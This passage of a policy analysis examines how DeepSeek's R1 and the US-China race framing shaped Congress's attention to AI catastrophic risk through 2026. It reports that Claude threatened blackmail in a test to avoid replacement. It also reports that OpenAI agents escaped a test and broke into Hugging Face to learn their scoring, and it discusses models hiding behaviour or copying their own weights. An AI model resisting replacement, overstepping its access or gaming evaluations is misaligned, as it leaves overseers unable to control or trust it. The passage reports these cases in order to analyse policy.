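A House science subcommittee held "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive" on 8 April. Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter about congressional hearings, summarises questions from 16 members. They asked about chips, export controls, censorship, privacy, state regulation, foreign researchers and cuts to federal science. One member asked where China stood in the AI "Cold War". The newsletter records no question about losing control of AI or about models helping people build weapons.

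A few remarks came close. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned about vulnerabilities from autonomous AI agents and wanted a team at NIST to look for threats. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the full committee, wanted more research on interpretability, but she said so while discussing how to protect data from adversaries. In her opening statement, Lofgren (2025) called the threat to American leadership in AI "plain as day for all to see". The newsletter is a summary and may leave out brief comments.

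Other hearings that month were similar. *AI on the Hill* (2025), a review of six of them by the law firm Freshfields, concluded that both parties agreed America must win the AI race with China. Members also worried about overregulation, bias and misuse. They disagreed about data centres, with Republicans wanting faster permits and Democrats raising concerns about civil liberties and the environment. The firm was advising companies that might face congressional investigations, so it had little reason to look for remarks about extinction.

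### The June hearing on beating China

On 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on China held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". John Moolenaar, the chairman, opened it by asking whether free nations or authoritarian regimes would lead in AI. But four of the 14 members who spoke, two Democrats and two Republicans, raised the possibility of people losing control of AI, according to the official transcript.

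Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said it showed humans fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He immediately added that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, which would try to "surveil and suppress us". The clip doesn't illustrate Chinese surveillance well, because the army in the film obeys no government. He then said that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe", and promised a bill requiring AGI to be aligned with human values.

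Two of the three witnesses also talked about losing control of AI. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said America was in two races: one with China for commercial and military advantage, and one towards superintelligence, which was "humanity against time". He wanted classified government tests for loss of control, and limited talks with China if uncontrollable AI seemed close, but he also wanted deregulation and faster deployment. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called winning the race "a necessary, but not sufficient, achievement" because America also had to get safety right. The third witness, the defence strategist Thomas Mahnken, was more worried that fear would slow America down.

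Much of the discussion was about an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional firm and let it read emails. The emails implied that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace Claude with another AI. In some versions of the test, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests, but that nobody had yet seen this in real use.

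| Member | What the member asked | How the witnesses answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neal Dunn, Republican | Risk: should he worry that Claude tried blackmail? | Race: Clark said no, because American companies publish such findings, and that severe risks could come from Chinese models |
| Dusty Johnson, Republican | Race: would getting safety right make America more likely to lose? | Race: Clark said safety would help American AI outsell China's, and Mahnken said too much of it could slow America down |
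| Nathaniel Moran, Republican | Race: how can America automate AI research while keeping China from doing so? | Both: Clark said an AI that sometimes blackmails people should not design its successor, and that ignoring this would lose the race |
| Moran again | Race: what line must China not cross? | Risk: Beall said the danger starts when an AI can build its own successors |
| Jill Tokuda, Democrat | Risk: could any country, including America, lose control of its AI? | None: she ran out of time and asked for written replies |
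| Ro Khanna, Democrat | Risk: should outside checks be compulsory for some high-risk uses? | Risk: Clark said it was too early, because government and industry first had to agree on tests |

Dunn's exchange with Clark is the clearest case of AI risk being absorbed into the debate about China. Dunn asked about an American model, and Clark's answer made China the main source of danger. Clark had a point, since outsiders knew about the blackmail only because Anthropic had published it, but publishing the problem didn't solve it. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave normally for months before changing. Clark said that developers could build a model to do this, and that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test for it. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better". The reverse happened when Moran asked Beall what China must not be allowed to do, and Beall described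 a danger that would be the same in any country.

Mahnken told the committee he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk. He was wrong, because Chinese companies had already signed safety pledges and Xi had warned the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks.

In June 2025, members of a House committee discussed loss of control in some detail, and in relation to an American model, even though the committee exists to compete with China. The dangers of AI came up during a discussion of China, the reverse of what happened in the 2023 Senate hearings that Leach analysed.

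Different committees held the April and June hearings and invited different kinds of witnesses, and Anthropic published its blackmail results between the two hearings. The difference between the hearings therefore doesn't mean that Congress grew more worried.

### Scoring every member of Congress

A broader study of Congress's views on AI used AI models for most of the reading. For about $300, an analyst had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for public statements on AI by every current member. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to all of humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. On the China scale, 0 meant a member did not treat China as relevant to AI, 50 meant China was one motive among several, and 100 meant it was the only motive.

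Claude found no substantial statements from 151 members of Congress, more than a quarter of the total. Only about 20 of the others seemed to take AGI seriously, with no obvious difference between the parties. Most members who talked about AI were thinking about China, and the most conservative were more likely than the most progressive to treat China as the only thing that mattered.

The analyst also wrote short notes on 21 members who took AGI seriously, in which the parties differ more. The table counts members as worried about safety even if the analyst wrote only "somewhat" or "maybe".

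| Members who take AGI seriously | Worried about safety | Mostly or only worried about losing to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats, and the independent Bernie Sanders | 10 | 1 |
| Republicans | 4 | 6 |

Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, is one of the six. She said that if America fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". We would expect this reasoning if concern about China were crowding out concern about AI risk. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, has become much more worried over the past five years. He compares the development of AI to evolution, which has produced many deceptive animals.

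The analyst called these scores subjective and noisy, and found at least one minor mistake when checking many of the quotations. A member who has said nothing about AGI in public may still worry about it. Some of the labels also rest on very little evidence. The label for Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, seems to come mainly from a podcast he recorded in 2023, and Tokuda's from the question she asked at the June hearing. The scores and the hearing are therefore partly the same evidence.

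The larger problem is that the analyst produced these scores only once, after R1, so they can't show whether Congress changed. Someone could find out by having the same models score statements from 2023, 2024 and 2025, and having people score a sample without seeing the dates.

### The freeze on state AI laws

Votes are better evidence than speeches about what politicians will give up for the race. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year freeze on enforcing most state AI laws to Trump's main tax and spending bill. On 21 May, the day before the House passed the bill by one vote, a subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation. *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that Republicans attacked Europe's AI Act and emphasised staying ahead of China. Adam Thierer repeated his April call for a freeze and, according to the R Street Institute, argued that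 European and state rules would together make it harder to stay ahead.

At the June hearing, Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked whether America would hold itself back without a freeze on state AI laws. None of the three witnesses clearly supported the freeze before Congress. Mahnken wanted more details. Beall agreed that thousands of state laws would slow American companies, but preferred to replace them with federal safety rules. He pointed to nuclear power, where he thought lax regulation had contributed to an accident and then to far stricter rules. Clark also wanted a federal law, and said the country should keep the option of acting through the states if there wasn't one.

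Six days later, on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to get it through the Senate, also voted to remove it.

The margin understates support for the freeze. Cruz had agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, with some exceptions for laws protecting children and artists. She abandoned the deal the day before the vote, which left most of the freeze's supporters with no reason to keep defending it. The China argument was not enough to get the freeze through a Republican Senate. But the opponents talked mainly about children, artists and the rights of states, so the vote is weak evidence of how many senators feared a catastrophe.

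### Laws on catastrophic risk

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that directly addresses catastrophic risk from AI. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

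New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring the act closer to California's law.

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would make American developers submit their most advanced models to government tests for risks including loss of control and use as weapons by foreign adversaries. Hawley had also proposed the most drastic bill against Chinese AI that January, so he evidently saw no conflict between cutting China off and regulating companies at home.

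| Measure | Main requirements | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, face lawsuits over mass harm | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Signed in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Signed in amended form in December 2025 |
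| Risk Evaluation Act, US Senate, 2025 | Submit advanced models to Energy Department tests before release | Not law by the end of 2025 |

California and New York, the two largest Democratic states, passed laws on catastrophic risk after R1's release, despite the talk of a race with China. The laws are weaker than SB 1047, California's earlier bill, because they mostly require companies to publish their plans and report what goes wrong. Newsom had objected to SB 1047 before DeepSeek became famous, so R1 can't be the reason California needed a milder bill. R1 might have made both states more cautious, but the bills' contents alone aren't enough to show whether it did.

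R1 did expose a gap in this kind of law. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. It would not have covered V3 or R1, even though R1 was close to the frontier and easy to jailbreak.

Congress passed no comparable law in 2025. Its best-known law on AI's harms that year, the Take It Down Act, covers intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill shows that two senators cared about catastrophic risk, but they could introduce it without anyone else's support.

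### News coverage and searches

A single news story can give a misleading picture of how much journalists cared about AI risk. For example, *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, a Fox Business article on the June hearing, quotes Johnson's question about whether safety would slow America down and Mahnken's worry that the country would tie itself "in knots". It leaves out Clark's reply that he saw no such tradeoff, the blackmail experiment, and members' discussion of losing control of AI. But this was one article from a business channel, and another outlet might have led with the blackmail experiment.

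Systematic counts would be better, but those published so far miss the important period or measure something else. CSET's count of competition and "killer robot" language ended in 2020. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI, along with interviews with 57 people who worked in the field. It identified three main debates, one of which was whether to slow down or speed up AI development, but its data cover 2018 to 2024 and so end just before R1's release. It also mentions an earlier study that sorted AI news into four narratives. One was existential risk, but none was a contest between countries, so the study's scheme would need another category to detect a shift towards describing AI as a race.

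*Understanding user perceptions of DeepSeek* (2026) examined 7,400 posts and 39,249 comments from January to May 2025 on a Reddit forum about DeepSeek. Activity rose sharply from January to February, then declined. Software classed 47% of the posts as positive, 24% as negative and 28% as neutral. The main subjects included open-source models, using DeepSeek, comparisons with ChatGPT, and censorship.

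The study can't show whether people became less interested in AI risk. It sampled a forum for people interested in one company's products, and it did not sort posts by whether they discussed AI as a risk or as a race with China. Surprise and fear were the most common emotions after neutrality, but a post the software labelled fearful could have been about privacy, jobs or anything else.

Google searches for DeepSeek rose sharply around R1's release, according to the same study, but people could have searched for the company without searching any less for AI's dangers. Checking whether interest shifted would require search figures for terms such as "AI extinction" and "AI race" over the same weeks, and no one seems to have published that comparison.

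A study of the press would have to count risk stories both in total and as a share of AI coverage. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI in a month, and ten mention catastrophic risk. If DeepSeek leads it to publish another 100 about China, the share that mention risk falls from 10% to 5%, although readers get as many articles about risk as before. Researchers would also need to count the articles that mention both risk and China, and check whether they present China as the source of the danger, because a fall in risk stories might mean that concern about risk had moved into coverage of China.

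## Race and risk arguments from late 2025 to December 2026

In 2026 American AI systems began to do some of the things safety researchers had warned about, while Chinese developers moved closer to the frontier. Warnings of catastrophe returned to Washington as talk of the race with China continued, and some politicians made both arguments in the same letter.

On 2 December 2025, Senators Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wrote to the White House's cyber director about cyberattacks carried out with Anthropic's AI. According to the company, Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used the AI that September to attack 30 organisations, and it had done most of the work. The senators urged the director to keep coordinating with Congress (Senator Hassan's office, 2025). The attack supported the risk argument because an American company had failed to stop people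 from misusing its model, and the race argument because those people had the Chinese government's backing.

### Everyone wants to win the race

In January 2026 Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the country was in an AI arms race with China. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* describes the remark as routine. The same month, Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that "we just keep saying it" and asked what strategies Congress had. His colleagues had many strategies but disagreed about which direction to take.

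| Member | What the member wanted, to keep up with China |
| --- | --- |
| Brett Guthrie, Republican | Let the president waive some environmental rules for mineral refineries |
| Andy Barr, Republican | Produce more coal to power data centres |
| Gregory Meeks, Democrat | Restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China |
| Brian Mast, Republican | Require some chips to verify their location, to catch smuggling |

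Meeks was attacking Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the profits, according to MeriTalk. He said the administration was "ceding our advantages in the AI race". By this point, politicians could say that America must win without committing to much. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that people used it to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits.

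The race with China remained an effective argument against a pause. Most Democrats wanted more safeguards, but few wanted to slow AI development. In late March, Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who had asked in 2025 how to keep America's best models out of Chinese hands, called the idea of a moratorium "idiocy," saying China would move faster.

### DeepSeek V4 and Claude Mythos

Later Chinese models at first caused less of a stir than R1. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, a partner at an American venture capital firm called it a "turning point in AI". Thorbecke (2025) was already asking whether people should get used to such releases, in *Are DeepSeek moments now the new normal?*

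DeepSeek previewed V4 on 24 April 2026. On the next trading day, South Korean and Taiwanese shares reached new highs, and an analyst told Reuters that the "wow factor" had come in 2025. Investors had come to expect cheap Chinese models, and several of DeepSeek's Chinese rivals now had models about as good as its own. DeepSeek said V4 was three to six months behind the best models.

In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Chris McGuire took V4 as evidence that export controls were working and called for tighter ones. Supporters of the controls had also called for tightening them after R1, but because the model was so good.

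An American model, Claude Mythos Preview, alarmed Congress more that month. Anthropic was limiting it to selected customers because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Representative Min's office, 2026) describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held with company executives and academics on 16 April. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether, in this "AI race", Americans "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

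Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Mark Beall, who had testified to the China committee in 2025, used the race as a reason to act on AI's dangers, warning that America could lose its competitive edge if Congress failed to act on national security concerns. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, had a different fear about control. He was concerned that an AI might stop American forces from killing someone because it considered the act immoral.

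On 13 May, 35 House members from both parties wrote to the cyber director about Mythos, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers plead for AI vulnerability disclosure plan*. They expected AI to find software flaws faster than anyone could fix them, so they wanted a plan for handling the reports and more access for trusted defenders to such tools. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) quotes them as writing that the lesson of Mythos "is not limited to cybersecurity or to just one company". The usual objection that slowing AI development would help China hardly applied, because they were asking the government to prepare for powerful AI, not asking anyone to build it more slowly.

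Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sent a more ambitious letter the same day. In his office's *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026), he describes a "dual mandate" of winning the race and dealing with AI's dangers, including the risk that people may be unable to keep powerful systems under control. He asked officials whether companies should have to report certain incidents, such as an AI trying to copy its own trained parameters off the company's computers.

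Banks rejected both a hands-off policy and rules so heavy that America would lose its lead. He wrote that AI able to do AI research better than humans would bring rapid, self-reinforcing improvement, and that "America must reach this threshold before the PRC". Banks accepted much of what the people most worried about losing control say about the danger, but many of them think nobody should cross that threshold yet.

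In June 2026 the balance between race and risk arguments was still uncertain. At a Senate hearing, members of both parties warned that America would lose its edge to China without stronger AI safeguards, but they discussed tightening chip export controls (*US Senate Hearing Highlights AI Race With China, Bipartisan Concerns*, 2026). Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security on 2 June. Reports followed that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its results on frontier models, and Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House about them on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models in July.

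### Kimi K3 and the Hugging Face break-in

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and this time analysts did call it another "DeepSeek moment", according to The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment* (2026). Compare the Cloud's *Kimi K3's benchmark results spark 'AI Sputnik moment' warnings among technology influencers* (2026) reports that GlobalData, a firm that tracks social media, found several prominent commentators calling it an "AI Sputnik moment". K3 beat the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one coding test. Gordon's *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (2026) reports that Amodei had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for another six months.

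Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) made the strongest claim that China had caught up, but its headline was true only of a few tests for a few weeks. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz was unimpressed, writing in *On Kimi K3* that many people "really, really want another DeepSeek moment to happen". A preliminary estimate of K3's overall ability matched the trend in Chinese models exactly. K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but ninth by mid-September, after four American companies had released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

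David Sacks, who had cited R1 to defend the repeal of Biden's order, now cited Kimi K3 to argue against new safety rules. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent tests, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. Sacks complained that America was "tying itself in knots" over data centres and government approval of models. "This is how you lose the AI race", he wrote in a post that Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes.

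K3 is poor evidence for this, because Moonshot caught up while American developers faced no compulsory federal safety tests. Sacks could reasonably reply that compulsory tests would make things worse from now on. But American rules could not stop Moonshot from letting anyone download K3, so a government worried about what such models can do has to prepare for them whether or not it regulates its own companies.

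A few days after K3's release, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Nobody had told them to do it. This was a small but real case of developers losing control of their AI. Previously, people had to illustrate that risk with experiments, such as Claude's blackmail in a fictional scenario.

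Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called it a "historic inflection point" and demanded an investigation. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in Congress with support from both parties, would make companies keep the means to slow down or suspend their systems, according to 5 Calls' campaign page *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter saying that AI was developing faster than people's ability to control it.

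Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, in its defence. Thorbecke (2026) reported in *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* that the Trump administration was then considering restrictions on Chinese models and that much of Silicon Valley objected. Thorbecke argued that a ban would leave everyone else free to use the models and would damage safety talks with Beijing. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 makes it harder to treat Chinese models only as a threat, though it does not show that open models are safe.

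### The September calls to slow down

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The post had more than 170 million views. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade.

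Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, said people who believed this kept building AI because of commercial incentives and because they thought they were racing "other, less responsible AI developers", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. He did not say those developers were Chinese, and the same belief would be just as much a reason to keep up with an American company.

In July, chief executives were still arguing that they could not slow down because China would catch up. On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that called on the industry to slow down and warned that rogue AI agents might take over the internet in as little as six months. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him the same day. In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) thought their fears were real but that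 competition, money and politics affected what they said.

Amodei had doubted in April 2025 that even companies in democracies would slow down. His plan now had three parts, and Anthropic promised to carry out the first on its own by giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. That takes a company little time and needs no agreement from China, so it is easier than a real slowdown. At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still described companies racing to build technology they did not know how to control (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*).

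OpenAI also changed its position. In March 2025 it used the race with China to argue against state AI laws. By May 2026 it supported an Illinois safety bill, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, was proposing a global governance system that could include China. On 9 September Lehane called for global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities" (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

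Many members of Congress were alarmed, and one House Democrat wanted to act "with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Ted Cruz had made the race argument in 2016 and led the Senate effort to freeze state AI laws in 2025, but he was now negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican leader. Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI's part in the break-in. Max Tegmark told Fox that concern about AI was uniting people as far apart as Bernie Sanders and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*).

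They did not agree on a law, as Gold and Wu pointed out in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026), published within a week of the resignation. Trump still opposed regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). At the end of the month he met AI executives at the White House and signed an agreement for companies to take voluntary steps. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

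It is hard to know how much the China argument contributed to this. Sacks had pressed it all summer, and it suited an administration that already disliked regulation. But Trump also called fears about AI a "hoax", and if he believed that, he had a reason to do nothing regardless of China. In California, Governor Newsom took the fears more seriously and signed two more AI safety laws despite the China argument, including one that sets up independent bodies to assess new frontier models.

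### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the most drastic restraint, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Replying to Coxon's warnings, Casar called the situation "an emergency".

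Warner's objection to a moratorium applies fully here, since an American ban would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. Tegmark replies that it makes little difference who builds an AI nobody can control, but this will persuade only people who think its builders would probably lose control.

The bill had not become law by December. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, a capability Banks wanted America to reach first. House Democrats had also discussed a select committee on AI with subpoena power, and because their party won the November elections, they will be able to create one in January 2027.

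### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Several researchers thought Mythos had made talks with China more urgent. Shortly before Trump visited Beijing in May, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposed a regular dialogue between governments that would first build a common understanding of the risks and leave specific deals for later. Singer (2026) thought it was a much better time to start a dialogue than 2024 had been.

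Banks, who distrusted arms control with China, suggested a test for which safety policies to discuss with it. If a policy would be good for America even if China cheated, officials should adopt it and invite China to do the same. Better security at AI companies and reporting of serious incidents would pass, but a pause would not for anyone whose main fear is falling behind.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC during the May visit that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because America was ahead. Two months later, K3 seemed to have cut the American lead to weeks, but the talks continued. By the time Trump and Xi met in September, newer American models had restored some of the lead, so Bessent's claim is hard to test.

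| Date in 2026 | What was agreed, or said to be | Where it appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | A protocol on AI safety | Bessent's CNBC interview |
| September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | An American announcement |
| November | The countries should "prevent the security risks of AI" and keep it "always under human control" | China's written account |
| November | Some "joint guardrails" are necessary | Trump's remarks to reporters |
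| November | AI should not act autonomously in major military actions | Bessent's remarks |

Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported the September announcement. An incident channel would pass Banks's test because each government would want to know if the other had lost control of a system.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China devoted one line of its written account to AI and that Trump gave no details of the guardrails. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement Bessent described. That agreement would go further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but without a text it is unclear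 what counts as a "major" action or whether China accepted Bessent's wording.

Each government also continued to treat the other's AI as a danger. In July, Xi had called on countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI. But in September, according to ABC News, his security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that "hostile forces" could use AI against China's political system, and named Claude and GPT as tools that could make hacking easier. American officials had given similar warnings about DeepSeek.

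### Competing on safety

Thorbecke argues that safety has itself become something for the two countries' companies to compete on. An analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026 had found that only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. Then, within weeks, several Chinese companies did more:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with outside tests of severe risks.
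- DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its parameters in stages.

The Chinese government also announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use, and in September it published a policy framework that added loss of control to its list of risks. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said that AI that can improve itself would require international cooperation.

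Thorbecke thinks this weakens what she calls America's favourite "but-China" argument, that America cannot slow down because China won't. It does weaken the claim Thomas Mahnken made to Congress in 2025 that Chinese developers care nothing for safety. But a company can publish a long safety report and still work as fast as it can. In the same month the framework appeared, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he felt he had "no choice" but to join the arms race.

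Competition over safety would do the most good if companies ran the same tests, so that customers and governments could compare how hard each company's models were to misuse or control. At present each developer largely chooses its own tests and decides what to publish, so a company can look safer than its rivals by testing less.

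## Did DeepSeek cause the turn or coincide with it?

DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office, and Nvidia's shares fell a week later. Nearly everything governments did about AI in 2025 came after the release and the inauguration, so it is easy to credit DeepSeek with changes that would have happened anyway. Judging its effect means asking what officials would have been saying and doing about AI by July 2025 if DeepSeek had released nothing that winter.

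If DeepSeek's release caused the turn, then without it people in the AI debate would still have been talking mainly about risk. If it sped up a turn already under way, they would have been moving towards talking about the race with China anyway, but more slowly or less far. If it only supplied a label, they would have done much the same things at about the same time, under a different slogan.

| Evidence | If DeepSeek caused the turn | If it sped the turn up | If it supplied a label |
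| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Little movement before 27 January 2025 and a lot soon after | Movement before, faster movement after | No change of pace |
| Who changed position | People who had put safety first | People who already saw a race and became more worried | Almost nobody |
| Reasons given | DeepSeek, for new decisions | DeepSeek, alongside older reasons | DeepSeek, for things people had already done or wanted |

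The answer may differ by subject, since the same release could sink share prices and do little to safety policy.

### What came before the market fell

| Date | Decision or proposal | Was DeepSeek a stated reason? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 | Republicans promise to repeal Biden's AI order | No |
| November 2024 | A commission advises Congress to start a "Manhattan Project" for AGI | No |
| 13–14 January 2025 | Biden extends chip licensing to most of the world and offers federal land for AI data centres | No |
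| 20–23 January 2025 | Trump repeals Biden's order, announces Stargate and asks for an AI action plan | No |
| February 2025 | Members of Congress propose banning DeepSeek from government devices | Yes |
| February 2025 | Vance plays down safety in Paris, and Britain renames its AI Safety Institute | No |
| March 2025 | OpenAI asks the White House for relief from state AI laws | Yes, as proof that America's lead was small |
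| April 2025 | The House committee on China recommends tighter export controls | Yes |
| April 2025 | The US government restricts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | No, it cited Chinese supercomputers |
| June–July 2025 | The American safety institute becomes CAISI, and the AI Action Plan appears | No |

The turn had clearly begun before the market fell, while Biden was still president. Rendall and colleagues date the Axios report about his staff's preoccupation with China to 18 January, two days before R1 came out. Scale AI's "AI War" advertisement also ran before share prices fell, though Transformer and The Diplomat disagree about which day it ran and in which newspaper.

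After 27 January, the people who cited DeepSeek mostly asked for bans, export controls or help for American companies. The people who changed safety policy gave reasons other than DeepSeek. Even the bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices was about data collection. Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, told Fortune (2025) that "the sky's the limit" for the government information China could collect through the app.

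Officials' stated reasons are imperfect evidence of DeepSeek's influence. Some officials may have left DeepSeek out because they didn't want to admit that a Chinese company had influenced them, and some may have mentioned it because doing so was politically useful. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

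### Who changed their mind?

R1 may have made Eric Schmidt more certain that China was catching up and that the United States should spend more to compete, but he already held both views. The Diplomat reports that he had put the United States two to three years ahead of China, and that after R1 he called DeepSeek's rise a "turning point" and wanted more American investment. But he had been calling for more spending to compete with China since at least 2021, and in December 2024 he told ABC that China had caught up remarkably over the previous six months.

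Chuck Schumer's language changed more, from guarding against doomsday in 2023 to winning in January 2025, and he named DeepSeek as the reason for alarm. But he had already asked for public investment in May 2024, when he and three other senators proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. Ted Cruz's message did not change. NOTUS's *China’s DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers* quotes him telling reporters that America was "in a global race for artificial intelligence", as he had said at his hearing in 2016.

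David Sacks is the clearest example of someone attaching DeepSeek's name to a decision already made. He cited R1 to defend the repeal of Biden's order a week after Trump had signed the repeal. Tariffs are a less obvious example. The law firm Mintz, in *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump’s AI Agenda* (2025), lists Trump's threat to tax Taiwanese chips as part of his reaction to DeepSeek, but he had proposed such tariffs during the election campaign.

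Mintz also says that some leading American AI companies publicly supported tighter export controls after R1, having previously complained about them, but does not name the companies. Anthropic was the most prominent supporter that week, but Dario Amodei had already recommended restricting rivals' access to chips in October 2024.

OpenAI did change course on openness. According to The Diplomat, it had stopped publishing its models' parameters with GPT-2 in 2019, citing safety. Within days of the market fall, Sam Altman promised a new open-source strategy, and OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models that August. This is the best example of a competitor's success weakening a policy that a company had justified on safety grounds. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because developers were starting to build on free Chinese models.

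No prominent official seems to have said that R1 persuaded them to worry less about catastrophe. That counts against the idea that DeepSeek converted a group of politicians who had put safety first. But people rarely announce such changes of mind, so the release could still have crowded out attention to risk.

### Two events in one week

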